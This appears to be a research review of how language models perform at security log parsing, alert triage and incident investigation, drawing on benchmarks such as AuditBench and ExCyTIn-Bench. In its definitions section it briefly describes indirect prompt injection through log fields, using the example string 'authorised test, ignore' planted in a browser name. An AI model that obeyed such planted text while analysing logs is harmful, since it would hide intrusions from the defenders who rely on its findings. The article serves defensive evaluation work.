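# Reliability of language models for security log analysis and incident reconstruction

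## Security logs, investigations and where language models come in

Computers, applications and network devices keep time-stamped records, called logs, of what happens on them. Security teams read these logs to find out whether someone has broken in and what the intruder did. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, defines a log as a record of events within an organisation's computing assets, with each entry describing one event. In larger organisations, a security operations centre (SOC) reads the logs, watches the systems for attacks and investigates alerts. The SOC team works from a security information and event management (SIEM) system, the database and alerting system in which the organisation gathers its security logs.

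Security teams now also use language models to analyze logs. These are programs trained on very large amounts of text that produce text in response to text. Teams use them to assess alerts, reconstruct intrusions and suggest who was responsible. How far defenders can rely on the answers is an open question, and it matters most when the attacker is an AI system.

### Four log entries

Here are four invented entries, in simplified formats, from WEB2, a Windows machine that runs a small company's online shop.

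```
203.0.113.45 - - [09/Mar/2026:02:09:52 +0000] "POST /upload.php?name=sync.ps1 HTTP/1.1" 200 512 "https://shop.example/account" "Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0)"

02:14:07 WEB2 LOGIN ok account=backup logon_id=0x5c31d2 source=203.0.113.45

02:15:31 WEB2 PROCESS pid=4120 program=powershell.exe parent=explorer.exe account=backup logon_id=0x5c31d2 command="powershell -File C:\uploads\sync.ps1"

02:16:04 WEB2 CONNECTION pid=4120 10.0.4.20:51544 -> 198.51.100.23:443 bytes_sent=48211034
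```

The web request follows a format that the Apache web server commonly writes. From left to right, it contains the address that the request came from; two dashes, where Apache would put the visitor's identity and user name if it had them; the time; the request itself; a status code (200 means success); the size of the reply in bytes; the page that the browser came from; and the browser's description of itself. The server fills in the address, time, code and size, though the address may belong to a proxy, a relay between visitor and server. The visitor's software supplies the rest and can supply false values. An attacker can put an English sentence where the browser's name should be, and the server will write it into the log. Apache's developers warn, in the manual that Debian distributes with the server, that text from the client can enter log files without escaping, the step that neutralises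 control characters.

The login entry gives the time, the machine, the outcome, the account, a logon ID (a number that Windows assigns to the session) and the address the login came from. Windows writes the entry on the machine that someone logged in to, according to Microsoft's *4624(S): An account was successfully logged on*, so an investigator has to look there rather than on the machine the person was using. Of these details, the person logging in supplies only the account name. That name must belong to a real account if the login succeeded, but the entry for a failed login holds whatever the person typed. A successful login proves that somebody had valid credentials, but that person may not have been the account's owner.

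The process entry records the number of the new process, the program, the parent program that started it, the account and the command line. Its logon ID matches the one in the login entry, which ties the script to that session. An intruder can choose the names of their own files and most of the text of the command. Microsoft's *4688(S): A new process has been created. (Windows 10)* recommends searching process names for words such as "mimikatz", the name of a password-stealing tool, but that search misses the tool if an intruder renames the file. Windows leaves the command line empty by default, so unless an administrator had switched the field on, the entry would show that PowerShell ran but not what it ran.

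The connection entry records the process number again, the local and remote addresses and ports, and the number of bytes sent. The operating system fills in every field. The intruder chooses the destination but can't write free text into the entry. Port 443 suggests encrypted web traffic, and the entry doesn't record what the 48 megabytes contained.

### From alert to report

At 02:20 the SIEM raises an alert because a server that normally answers requests has sent a large amount of data to an address it never contacted before. The analyst on duty begins with alert triage, which means deciding whether an alert reflects a real attack or a false alarm. NIST's guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes an event, anything observable that happens on a computing asset, from an incident, which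 puts information or systems in actual or imminent danger or breaks law or security policy. A nightly backup to a new storage provider would produce much the same alert. Dismissing a real attack lets the intruder continue undisturbed, while pursuing a false alarm takes some hours and delays work on other alerts.

The analyst decides that the alert is real and asks where else the intruder has been. The address 198.51.100.23 is now an indicator of compromise, a trace that shows an intruder was present. A search for it shows that a second machine, the file server FILE1, contacted the same address at 02:31. An analyst who had searched only WEB2 would have left FILE1 under the intruder's control. Nelson and colleagues count estimating an incident's magnitude among the hardest parts of the work, and warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on other machines, unnoticed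 by the organisation. Teams also run such searches when no alert has pointed to an attack, a practice called threat hunting.

The analyst next puts the events in order: upload, login, script, connection, FILE1. Incident reconstruction means working out from the records what an intruder did, in what order and with what effect. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates temporal links between pieces of evidence from causal ones, and a reconstruction needs both. The upload came four minutes before the login, but the four entries don't show how the intruder got the password for the backup account. An analyst who starts the timeline at the login will change that password but leave the upload page open. Recorded times can also be inaccurate. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian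 and colleagues, 2026) matched the official attack times in a large public dataset to its log entries and found that the two often differed by seconds, which is enough to put two steps in the wrong order. Analysts commonly label the steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' aims (tactics) and methods (techniques). They would label the 48-megabyte transfer as exfiltration, the theft of data, and the spread to FILE1 as lateral movement.

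Containment means stopping the spread, so the company disconnects both machines and disables the backup account. If FILE1 was harmless, this needlessly cuts staff off from their files for a morning. Waiting is also risky, because an intruder who stays connected can gain further access or reach other systems. Nelson and colleagues make this point about teams that deliberately delay containment to watch the intruder. They suggest that organisations consider automating some containment actions, but they also want incident handlers to be able to choose and carry out such actions manually.

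The report goes to managers and, where the law requires it, to regulators and affected customers. Errors are hardest to undo at this stage, since other organisations may block the addresses the report lists or warn people about a theft that never happened. The report may also include an attribution, a judgment of who, or what kind of actor, carried out the intrusion. The four entries support almost no attribution, because they show only two outside addresses and a working password.

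### Reading an excerpt, or running the search

There are two ways to use a model in this work. In the simpler one, a person or a program gives the model an excerpt, such as the four entries above, and asks whether it shows an attack. Anand and colleagues designed their test, AuditBench, for this arrangement. They assume that an analyst already has an alert or some other pointer to a limited set of log lines. Whoever picks the excerpt therefore limits what the model can find. A model given only the entries from WEB2 can't discover FILE1, however well it reads them.

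The other way is to let the model search. An analysis agent is a language model that runs searches and tools in several steps to investigate on a person's behalf. It might start from the alert and write a database query:

```
SELECT * FROM connections WHERE remote_address = '198.51.100.23'
```

The database returns rows for WEB2 and FILE1. The agent reads them, writes a second query for logins on FILE1, and continues until it has enough information for a report. An agent can find FILE1 without help, but it can also search the wrong table, treat an empty result as proof that nothing happened, or stop too early. A person who sees only the final report may not notice these mistakes. Anand and colleagues contrast their work with ExCyTIn-Bench, a benchmark in which models query a database of logs from Microsoft services to answer questions about an incident.

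### Why logs do not fit

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. The instructions, the log data, the results of earlier queries and the model's own working all count toward this limit.

Security logs quickly outgrow a model's context window. Anand and colleagues worked with windows of 128,000 tokens, a common minimum for models at the time, and about 1,000 raw log lines filled one. One of their staged attacks lasted five minutes and left 1,229,728 raw lines. At the same density, even a window of a million tokens would hold less than one per cent of them.

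The most obvious remedy is to split the log into chunks, have the model read each one separately, and use a program to join the answers. The model then reads every line, but never two distant lines together. If the login falls in one chunk and the script in the next, each may look harmless. Anand and colleagues varied the chunk size for two models and found results fairly stable, though the smallest chunks sometimes left out context that the model needed.

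Retrieval means picking out the relevant material and giving the model only that. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. The system runs a set of prewritten searches over the logs and condenses the hits into summaries, such as a count of serious alerts by machine. It then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When an analyst asks a question, the system converts it the same way and passes the model the summaries whose embeddings are closest to the question's, seven by default.

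In one case from Cadet and colleagues, 3,694 log entries recorded a malware infection. A summary of intrusion alerts included the internal address 10.1.17.215 but no username. A summary of login traffic linked that address to an account and a workstation, and a summary of downloads showed the malicious script arriving. The model could connect the three summaries because they shared the address. Without retrieval, Cadet and colleagues sent each model as many raw entries as would fit, between 22 and 158. Those were the earliest entries, mostly harmless start-up activity, and every model missed the fake website and all three servers the attacker used for control. The comparison is a little unfair to models working without retrieval, since a program could have fed in the whole log piece by piece. Cadet and colleagues estimate that this would have taken more than five hours, compared with two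 minutes with retrieval. Their retrieval method is also limited because they wrote its searches for the kinds of attack they tested, and a new kind of attack needs new searches.

A third approach condenses the log into a graph. Each line records one thing acting on another, such as PowerShell reading the file sync.ps1 or connecting to 198.51.100.23. The nodes are processes, files and network addresses, and many repeated low-level events become a single link. This reduced the staged attack with 1,229,728 raw lines to 5,198 lines, or 13 chunks of the size that Anand and colleagues used for condensed logs. The model cannot recover any detail that the conversion drops.

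### Measuring right and wrong answers

To score a model, researchers need to know what actually happened, which is called the ground truth. They usually know it because they staged the attack or because someone published a solution. Suppose a SOC gives a model 1,000 alerts, of which 20 reflect real attacks.

| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raises the alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
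| Model raises no alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of real attacks that the model finds: 18 of 20, or 90 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it calls malicious, here 49 of 980, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real attacks, 18 of 67, or about 27 per cent. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are:

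F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.41

Precision depends heavily on how rare attacks are. If the same model, with the same recall and false-positive rate, were given 500 attacks and 500 harmless alerts, its precision would rise to about 95 per cent. A test set split evenly between attacks and harmless items therefore makes a model look far more useful than it would be in a SOC where nearly every alert is false.

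The unit of counting matters just as much. Anand and colleagues divide false alarms by the number of chunks for triage and by the number of log lines for their other tasks. Ten false alarms are a rate of 50 per cent among 20 chunks but 0.05 per cent among 20,000 lines, although the analyst has ten to clear up in both cases.

Recall alone can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Cadet and colleagues asked several models which suspicious outside addresses an infected machine had contacted, in a case with one confirmed answer. GPT-5.2 found that address and so achieved full recall, but it listed seven addresses in total. One was definitely wrong because it belonged to the infected machine itself, inside the network. Some of the others may have deserved suspicion, since the reference answers covered only confirmed indicators.

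A fabricated finding is a statement in a model's report that the records do not support, such as an invented event, lookup or link. For example, the claim that payroll files left WEB2 would be a fabricated finding, because the connection entry records the amount of data but not its content.

A planted instruction is text that an attacker gets into a log to steer the model reading it, such as a browser name set to "authorised test, ignore". It is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which commands reach a model through the material it processes rather than from its user.

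Logs of an attack also tend to contain attack code, so a hosted model or its provider may block a defender's request that includes them. This is called a guardrail refusal.

### Kinds of evidence

Only controlled tests can give error rates, because their ground truth is known, but their attacks are tidier than real ones. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that AuditBench contains no attacks designed to evade a language model, that its triage task leaves out attacks whose traces spread over very long periods, and that its harmless activity may not cover everything that sets off false alarms in practice. Experiments with planted instructions show that an attack can work against a particular model and set-up, but they do not measure how often real attackers try it.

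Two documented investigations of an attack run by AI agents show the tools working at full scale on a real case, but there is no verified account of the attack to check their findings against, and one case cannot show how often the tools are right. Case reports that bear on attribution come from organisations with access to evidence that outsiders often cannot check. Studies of working analysts show how people use a model's answers, including whether they catch its mistakes, but they measure the person and the model together, so they provide little evidence of the model's accuracy on its own.

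## Tests on log excerpts: parsing and alert triage

Before analysts can search the logs of many machines together, software has to break each line into its parts. This step, log parsing, separates the fixed text that a program always writes from the values that change. Suppose that FILE1, the second machine in the invented intrusion, runs Linux and records remote logins like this:

```
Mar  9 02:29:48 FILE1 sshd[2210]: Accepted password for backup from 10.0.4.20 port 50122
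Mar  9 08:05:33 FILE1 sshd[2975]: Accepted password for maria from 10.0.4.31 port 61044
```

Both lines follow one template:

```
<date> <host> sshd[<process>]: Accepted password for <user> from <address> port <port>
```

Once a parser has found the template and named the fields, an analyst can search for every login from 10.0.4.20, the address of WEB2, without knowing how each program words its messages. Parsing doesn't show whether a login was malicious, but a parsing mistake can hide evidence from every later step. If the parser infers the template `Accepted password for <user>`, it will store "backup from 10.0.4.20 port 50122" as the user's name, and a search of the address field will miss the intruder's login to FILE1.

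### How language models parse logs

Many people still write log parsers by hand. Piet, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Parsing for Security Logs*, report needing a 3,616-character search pattern to extract the successful connections from one SSH log. Older automatic parsers, such as the widely used Drain, rely on line length and recurring words. A language model can also use the meaning of words, so it can recognise "maria" as a user name even from a single line. LLMParser, LogParser-LLM and LogPrompt were early systems built on this idea.

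Most current systems show the model only some of a log's lines. A program groups lines that look alike and sends the model a few from each group, sometimes with examples that a person has already parsed. The model returns a template, the program stores it, and ordinary code matches later lines against it. This saves a great deal of work. One public log, for example, has 11.2 million lines but only 46 templates. It also gives attackers fewer chances to steer the model through text in a log, since the model never reads most of the lines.

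Piet and colleagues built a system called Matryoshka that also gives fields consistent names, so that a search for "source_ip" doesn't miss lines the model labelled "src_ip". It then tries to match those names to a public standard for security data, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework. Searches on Matryoshka's own field names returned 95 per cent of the right lines on average, with 96 per cent precision, while a simple text search returned 80 per cent, with 94 per cent precision. Searches on the standard's names returned only 69 per cent, with 66 per cent precision. The model was much better at describing a field than at finding its official name among tens of thousands.

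### How accurate the parsers are

Researchers mostly score parsers on grouping accuracy, the share of lines sorted into the right group, and parsing accuracy, the share for which the parser gets the template exactly right. Beck, Landauer and colleagues (2025) found in *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* that the parser Drain grouped 96 per cent of lines from the Thunderbird supercomputer correctly but got the template right for only 5 per cent. Parsing accuracy can be too strict. A parser that splits an address and port into two fields is marked wrong if the reference answer keeps them together, even though two fields may suit an analyst better.

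Beck and colleagues reviewed 29 parsing methods based on language models and tested seven of them. Only two, LogBatcher and LILAC, clearly beat the older parsers. The researchers also included 2,000 lines from the Linux audit system, which keeps a detailed security record of activity on a machine. The parsers' developers had probably not tuned for this log. LogBatcher averaged 83 per cent parsing accuracy over all the logs but scored zero on this one. LILAC reached 78 per cent on it after seeing four labelled examples. Many of the systems fell short of their published scores, though Beck and colleagues had to repair some of the code before it would run, and their main model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

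LILAC also did poorly on audit logs in tests by Piet and colleagues. On a 0-to-1 measure of how closely the templates match the reference, LILAC scored 0.33 and Matryoshka 0.99. The comparison favours Matryoshka, because its developers made the reference answers by correcting Matryoshka's output and gave LILAC only one labelled example. Still, both groups found that a good average on the usual test logs is weak evidence of accuracy on the logs an investigator most needs.

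Rare messages are another weak point. *TRAIL* (Hodaeian, Li and Chen, 2026) examined 14 public logs with about 50 million lines and 3,484 templates. A fifth of the templates had fewer than five lines each, 1,446 lines in total. A parser could therefore get all of those lines wrong and still score above 99.99 per cent. One of these rare templates records repeated failed logins and occurs twice in more than 16 million lines.

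Three parsers running on a small Llama model were less accurate on rare templates than on the rest. Parsing accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.39 for LILAC, from 0.82 to 0.60 for LibreLog and from 0.80 to 0.67 for EFParser. Hodaeian and colleagues think the parsers have too few similar lines to compare. If the only SSH login in a log is the intruder's, nothing in the log shows that a word such as "backup" is a value and not part of the fixed message. They had a model generate extra lines with the same structure and different values before it inferred the template, which raised accuracy on rare templates by 19 per cent over the best existing parser.

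In two other approaches, the model writes patterns or code that then process the log. In *DeepParse* (2026), a model writes search patterns in advance and fixed code applies them, with 98 per cent parsing accuracy on Thunderbird. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) uses no permanent parser. Instead, a model writes new extraction code for each question, and an analyst can read the code before running it. It is hard to say which approach is best because studies differ in their data, reference templates and scores, as the review *LLM4Log* (2026) points out. *KELP* (2026) also argues that results on the most popular test logs often depend on patterns people wrote for those logs beforehand. A team that adopts any of these parsers should keep the original log lines and test the parser on rare security events from its own machines.

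### AuditBench

Judging whether a log shows an attack is harder than parsing it. AuditBench, a test by Anand and colleagues, covers this with 51 scenarios and four tasks. In triage, the model decides whether an excerpt shows an attack at all. In the other three tasks, it looks for lateral movement, exfiltration or persistence (anything that lets an intruder keep access, such as a new account or a scheduled program). A correct answer must include specifics. For lateral movement, for example, the model must name the time of the connection and the machine at the other end.

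Anand and colleagues staged 25 of the scenarios on their own Windows and Linux machines. These were five attacks for each task and five periods of ordinary work, including one in which the user reads email and plays sudoku. They took the other 26 from OpTC, a large public dataset released by the US defence research agency DARPA that includes logs from staged attacks. Ten of the OpTC scenarios are harmless, and five of those come from moments when an existing attack detector had raised a false alarm, which makes them a reasonable approximation of the alerts analysts receive.

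The five models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each rated what it found as low, medium or high suspicion, and only "high" counted as an alarm. These are the results on OpTC, with attacks found first and false alarms second:

| Model | Triage | Lateral movement | Persistence | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5; 12 | 1 of 19; 3 | 3 of 4; 3 | 2 of 2; 0 |
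| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5; 12 | 3 of 19; 12 | 3 of 4; 7 | 2 of 2; 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5; 24 | 1 of 19; 15 | 2 of 4; 18 | 2 of 2; 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5; 115 | 7 of 19; 30 | 3 of 4; 22 | 2 of 2; 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5; 116 | 6 of 19; 33 | 4 of 4; 34 | 2 of 2; 22 |

Every model caught all five attacks in triage, but false alarms ranged from 12 to 116 among 145 harmless chunks. The perfect recall means much less for the Gemini models than for GPT-5. Anand and colleagues count an attack as caught if the model flags any of its chunks, and each attack scenario had three to seven. A program that flagged four in five chunks at random would catch all five attacks about 99 times in 100. One that flagged chunks at random at GPT-5's rate would catch all five only about once in 200 times, so GPT-5 was clearly responding to something in the logs.

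The models did worst at detecting lateral movement. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most, with 7 of 19 instances, and GPT-5 found one. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised 39 alarms, of which 33, roughly five out of six, were false. The false-positive rates look tiny because they are measured per log line, and 33 is only 0.05 per cent of 61,121 lines. Exfiltration was the easiest task overall. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini made no mistakes in it on OpTC, although there were only two attacks to find.

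The models ranked differently in the laboratory scenarios. In triage on condensed logs, Llama 4 Maverick caught all five attacks without a false alarm, while GPT-5 mini missed three. GPT-5 caught all five but raised three false alarms among 21 harmless chunks. Both Gemini models again flagged most chunks, 18 of 21.

#### Size, data format and prompts

Larger models didn't reliably perform better. On condensed laboratory logs, the best small model had a higher F1 score than the best large one in three of the four tasks. On OpTC, the two tied in triage and exfiltration, the small models led slightly in lateral movement, and the large ones led in persistence. The comparison favors the small models somewhat, since it takes the best of three small models and the best of only two large ones.

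The effect of condensing the logs depended on the model. Llama 4 Maverick did better with condensed logs in every task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well with raw logs, and in the persistence task its F1 score was 1.00 on raw logs and 0.47 on condensed ones. The contrast was sharpest for GPT-5 mini, which caught all three attacks in the raw logs of the Linux triage scenarios and none in the condensed versions. There were few attacks, and lateral movement had only one that the models could read in raw form. Still, a team can't assume that a format that suits one model will suit its replacement.

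The prompt also affected the results. Anand and colleagues wrote one prompt with definitions and output rules, then a second with more precise descriptions of attacker behaviour, examples, and an instruction to weigh the evidence before giving a verdict. With the second prompt, GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 0.12 to 0.58 in persistence and from 0.12 to 0.62 in exfiltration, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. In triage on condensed logs, the second prompt improved Llama 4 Maverick's results but worsened Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Some of the gain may not carry over to other logs, because the researchers refined the prompt by studying false alarms from their own laboratory scenarios, and the scores include results on those scenarios.

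When "medium" suspicion also counted as an alarm, most models raised more false alarms and caught few additional attacks. Llama 4 Maverick had already caught every attack in triage on condensed logs, and its false-positive rate there rose by 66 percentage points. GPT-5 was the exception, as the looser rule improved its F1 score in every task on raw logs. Teams therefore need to choose this threshold separately for each model, using cases with known answers.

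#### Explanations and false alarms

Anand and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the models' explanations of their verdicts from 1 to 5 against a description of the real attack. The grades averaged 3.79 for triage, 4.23 for exfiltration, 4.42 for persistence and 4.64 for lateral movement. Two of the researchers also graded 30 of the explanations, and Gemini's grade was within one point of theirs 93 per cent of the time. The scores are good, but they cover only attacks that the models caught, and an analyst reading an explanation doesn't yet know whether the alarm is real.

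The explanations of false alarms can sound just as convincing. Nineteen false alarms were each raised by at least four of the five models, and the researchers read the reasoning behind each one. In 18 cases the models relied heavily on the name of a file, program or task. GPT-5 mini took the name of a harmless script, `login_keys_64bit.bat`, as a strong sign of password theft, and several models flagged a scheduled task named "clear_logs". In 17 cases the models also cited the order of events, such as one program starting another. An intruder can choose ordinary file names, so a model that relies on names may both flag harmless scripts and miss a malicious one called `backup.bat`. AuditBench doesn't test whether models miss attacks disguised this way, because none of its attacks try to fool a language model.

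Four of the 19 may not have been real mistakes. OpTC's publishers had labelled the activity harmless, but it included switching off system integrity checks and changing Outlook's anti-spam settings, which many analysts would want to know about.

Most false alarms came from only one or two models. On condensed logs, 350 came from one or two models and 19 from four or more. When the same models processed the same scenarios in both formats, only one of 75 false alarms appeared in both. Anand and colleagues suggest combining several models for this reason, but they didn't test how many real attacks the combination would miss.

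The benchmark's biggest weakness is its small size. Each half has only five triage attacks, and a model that catches 60 per cent of attacks on average would catch all five about once in 13 tries. All five models also date from 2025 and have newer successors.

### Results with newer models

Newer models have done better in some tests, although none of these repeats AuditBench. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on 100 network alerts, made up of 50 real attacks and 50 false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified all the attacks and 46 of the false alarms. In a second set of five attacks and 30 false alarms, Claude and GPT-5 each recognised four attacks. GPT-5 dismissed all 30 false alarms, Claude dismissed 27, and the older and cheaper GPT-4o mini dismissed only 14.

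*OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested ten models on invented records of employees who had turned against their company. At the first stage, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 2 per cent of the harmless material and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 81 per cent. Llama's final verdicts on the suspects were still as accurate as those of seven other models, so a score based on verdicts alone would not have shown the difference.

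*HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to AuditBench, tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on audit logs from three public datasets. The results depended heavily on the data. In an older DARPA dataset, the models' average precision was 0.84 on one group of logs and 0.78 on another. In its noisier successor, the corresponding figures were 0.24 and 0.07. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the most cautious models, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most prone to false alarms. Flash had also raised many false alarms in AuditBench, almost as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro in triage, which suggests that the prompt used there was not the only cause.

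A model could also have high precision and still perform poorly. On one set of logs, every item GPT-4.1 reported belonged to the attack, but its Matthews correlation coefficient was only 0.25, where 1 means that a model found every attack item and raised no false alarms. When there are no false alarms and nearly all the data is harmless, the coefficient is roughly the square root of recall, the share of attack items found, so GPT-4.1's recall must have been only about 6 per cent.

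Sun and colleagues also found that asking a model three times and taking the majority answer helped, especially with less stable models, but further repeats added little. They conclude that current models are better suited to triage and investigation than to primary detection. They cut each excerpt around a known attack, which made the test easier because the models never had to analyze a day without one.

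### When almost everything is harmless

On most days, almost every line in a log is harmless, which changes what the AuditBench scores mean in practice. Take GPT-5's triage result on OpTC, with every attack caught and a false-positive rate of 8.3 per cent, and suppose that one chunk in 1,000 contains an attack:

False alarms = 999 × 0.083 ≈ 83

Precision = 1 / (1 + 83) ≈ 1.2 per cent

The analyst would have to read 84 alarms to find the real one. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80 per cent rate, there would be about 800. Security researchers have long known this problem as the base-rate fallacy. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) traces it to Stefan Axelsson, who showed that even a 1 per cent false-positive rate can overwhelm a team with false alarms if traffic is high enough.

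A thousand chunks is only about an hour of condensed logs from one machine, since the five one-minute excerpts that Anand and colleagues took from uninvolved OpTC machines filled 87 chunks. Reading everything with a model like this would therefore produce more than 80 false alarms per machine per hour. For half of the alarms to be real, the model could raise only one false alarm in 999 harmless chunks. AuditBench is too small to show whether a model is that good, because a model with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would still have a nearly one in four chance of raising no false alarms on its 145 harmless OpTC chunks.

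Precision is higher when another detector has already picked out the suspicious cases, which is the situation AuditBench is designed for. *CORTEX* (2025) cites one study in which nearly 99 per cent of alerts were false and industry surveys that put the share at 40 to 45 per cent. If the model performs as before, its precision is about 11 per cent when 10 in 1,000 alerts are real and about 94 per cent when 550 are.

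According to the yardstick in *SIR-Bench* (2026), experienced analysts catch 85 to 90 per cent of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. Their false-positive rate would then be 20 to 30 per cent, which is higher than GPT-5's on OpTC, though the analysts' figure is for whole alerts and GPT-5's is for chunks of log.

### Adding a second check

A second check could remove many of the false alarms. If a second model had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag the real attack and about 7 of the 83 false alarms, so precision would rise from 1.2 to about 13 per cent. Real models' mistakes are not fully independent, as their shared tendency to label "clear_logs" suspicious showed. A second check can also wrongly dismiss a real attack, and the example contains only one.

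*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured this trade-off with Gemini 4 in a simulation of a large cloud company's systems, with 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack. Conventional detectors raised the alerts, and the model then read each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and could close it as harmless. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from about 33 a day to 3, but it left 12 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found with no open alert. A smaller Gemini model left 17 with none. At Gemini 4's rates, the example of 1,000 chunks would end with about eight false alarms and a nearly one-in-three chance that the model had discarded the only real attack.

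The models in AuditBench mostly flagged too much, while Canale's dismissed too many alerts. The two studies used different models and data, but they also set different tasks. AuditBench asked models to look for signs of an attack, whereas Canale gave them alerts and let them close the ones they judged harmless. A model's performance on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on the other.

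Canale got better results by deciding in advance which alerts the model could close. In his final design, the most serious alerts go straight to an analyst, and the model can close the others only if it reports at least 90 per cent confidence. Over three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 attacks, of which only 25 could have been missed because of the model's decisions. Gemini 4 missed none of them and reduced false alarms from about 18 a day to 6. It closed 109 alerts that contained traces of an attack, but each of those attacks had set off another alert that stayed open. In three new simulated periods, it missed four attacks.

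The confidence rule works only if the model's stated confidence reflects how likely its answer is to be correct. A small model that Canale trained for the job gave 90 per cent confidence for every answer, so the rule never stopped it, and it missed 15 of the 25 attacks.

A second check cannot recover an attack that the first stage missed. Canale's detectors found 113 of 128 attacks of the types he had used to tune their rules, but only 14 of 81 of the types he had held back. Gemini 4 could not catch the other 67 because it received no alerts about them.

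## Tests in which the model must search the logs itself

Two benchmarks test analysis agents, which search the logs themselves, and the results differ widely. In ExCyTIn-Bench, an agent searches a database to answer a question about an attack, and the best model earns about 60 per cent of the available credit. In the Cyber Defense Benchmark, the agent gets no question and must find the malicious events itself, and the best model finds about 4 per cent of them.

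### How ExCyTIn-Bench turns an attack into questions

In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026) staged eight attacks on the systems of Alpine Ski House, a fictional company used to demonstrate security products. They modelled the attacks on real ones, including a ransomware campaign and a takeover of business email accounts. The logs fill 57 tables and cover logins, email, running programs and network traffic. Some tables also hold alerts from the company's security software.

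Each alert lists the things involved in it, such as machines, accounts, files and addresses. Wu and colleagues call these entities. They link every alert to its entities, so two alerts that share an entity become connected. For the invented intrusion at the online shop, part of the resulting graph might look like this:

```
alert 1: large transfer from WEB2      -> WEB2, sync.ps1, 198.51.100.23
alert 2: unusual connection from FILE1 -> 198.51.100.23, FILE1, archive.exe
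```

A program picks a start alert and an end alert. It takes the two entities in the start alert that are farthest from the end alert, here WEB2 and sync.ps1. The answer is the entity in the end alert that is farthest from the start alert, here archive.exe. A language model then writes a question, such as "At 02:16 the script sync.ps1 on WEB2 sent a large amount of data to an outside address. Which program on another machine later contacted the same address?" To answer, the agent has to find the address, 198.51.100.23, in the records from WEB2 and search for it in the records from other machines.

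Wu and colleagues generated 7,542 questions this way and used 589 of them as the test. In 459 of the test questions, the chain of evidence from the starting alert to the answer has at most three links, as in the example.

The agent can take up to 25 steps, each a database query or a final answer. It gets no description of the tables, which have about 1,700 columns in total, so it must first find out what they contain. Writing valid queries seems to be much of the difficulty, since models whose queries worked more often also scored higher (a correlation of 0.86).

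A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can earn partial credit if it includes an intermediate finding. The last finding before the answer is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and so on. In the example, an agent that answered "198.51.100.23" would get 0.4. A model's score is its average over all questions, so a model that scores 0.6 answered at most 60 per cent of them correctly.

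### Scores on ExCyTIn-Bench

When the benchmark first came out in 2025, the best score was o4-mini's 0.368. Newer models have done much better:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.293 |
| o4-mini | 0.368 |
| o3 | 0.456 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.562 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.582 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 |

The GPT-5 score comes from Microsoft (2025) and the others from Wu and colleagues. The latest update to the project's page, Microsoft's *ExCyTIn-Bench*, added the last two models in the table on 25 November 2025, so the scores don't cover models released since then.

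With 589 questions, chance alone could move a score of 0.606 by about 0.04 in either direction, so the order of the top two models is uncertain. The rise from 0.368 is far too large to be due to chance. Scores also varied by attack. The best score on the email takeover was 0.825, while no model got above 0.506 on a long intrusion in which the attackers stole credentials and compromised the company's domain. With only eight attacks, a different selection could have changed the averages noticeably.

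The alerts also help the agent. In a test with GPT-4o and a limit of 15 steps, Wu and colleagues removed the alert tables, and the score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. When they kept only the alert tables, it rose to 0.459. This is expected, since the questions come from those tables and the other logs are mostly a distraction. The standard test therefore measures how well a model investigates after other software has already noticed the attack, and an intruder who sets off no alerts is harder to follow.

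Some of the published gains wouldn't be available in a real incident. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.354 with one attempt and 0.563 with up to three. The extra attempts depended on the benchmark's score to show whether the previous answer was right, and a SOC has nobody to mark answers.

### Hunting without a question

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) sets a task much closer to threat hunting. The agent gets a database of Windows event logs and must submit the exact times of the malicious events. It receives a threat briefing and can run up to 50 queries, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, but it isn't told which machine to start with or how many events there are.

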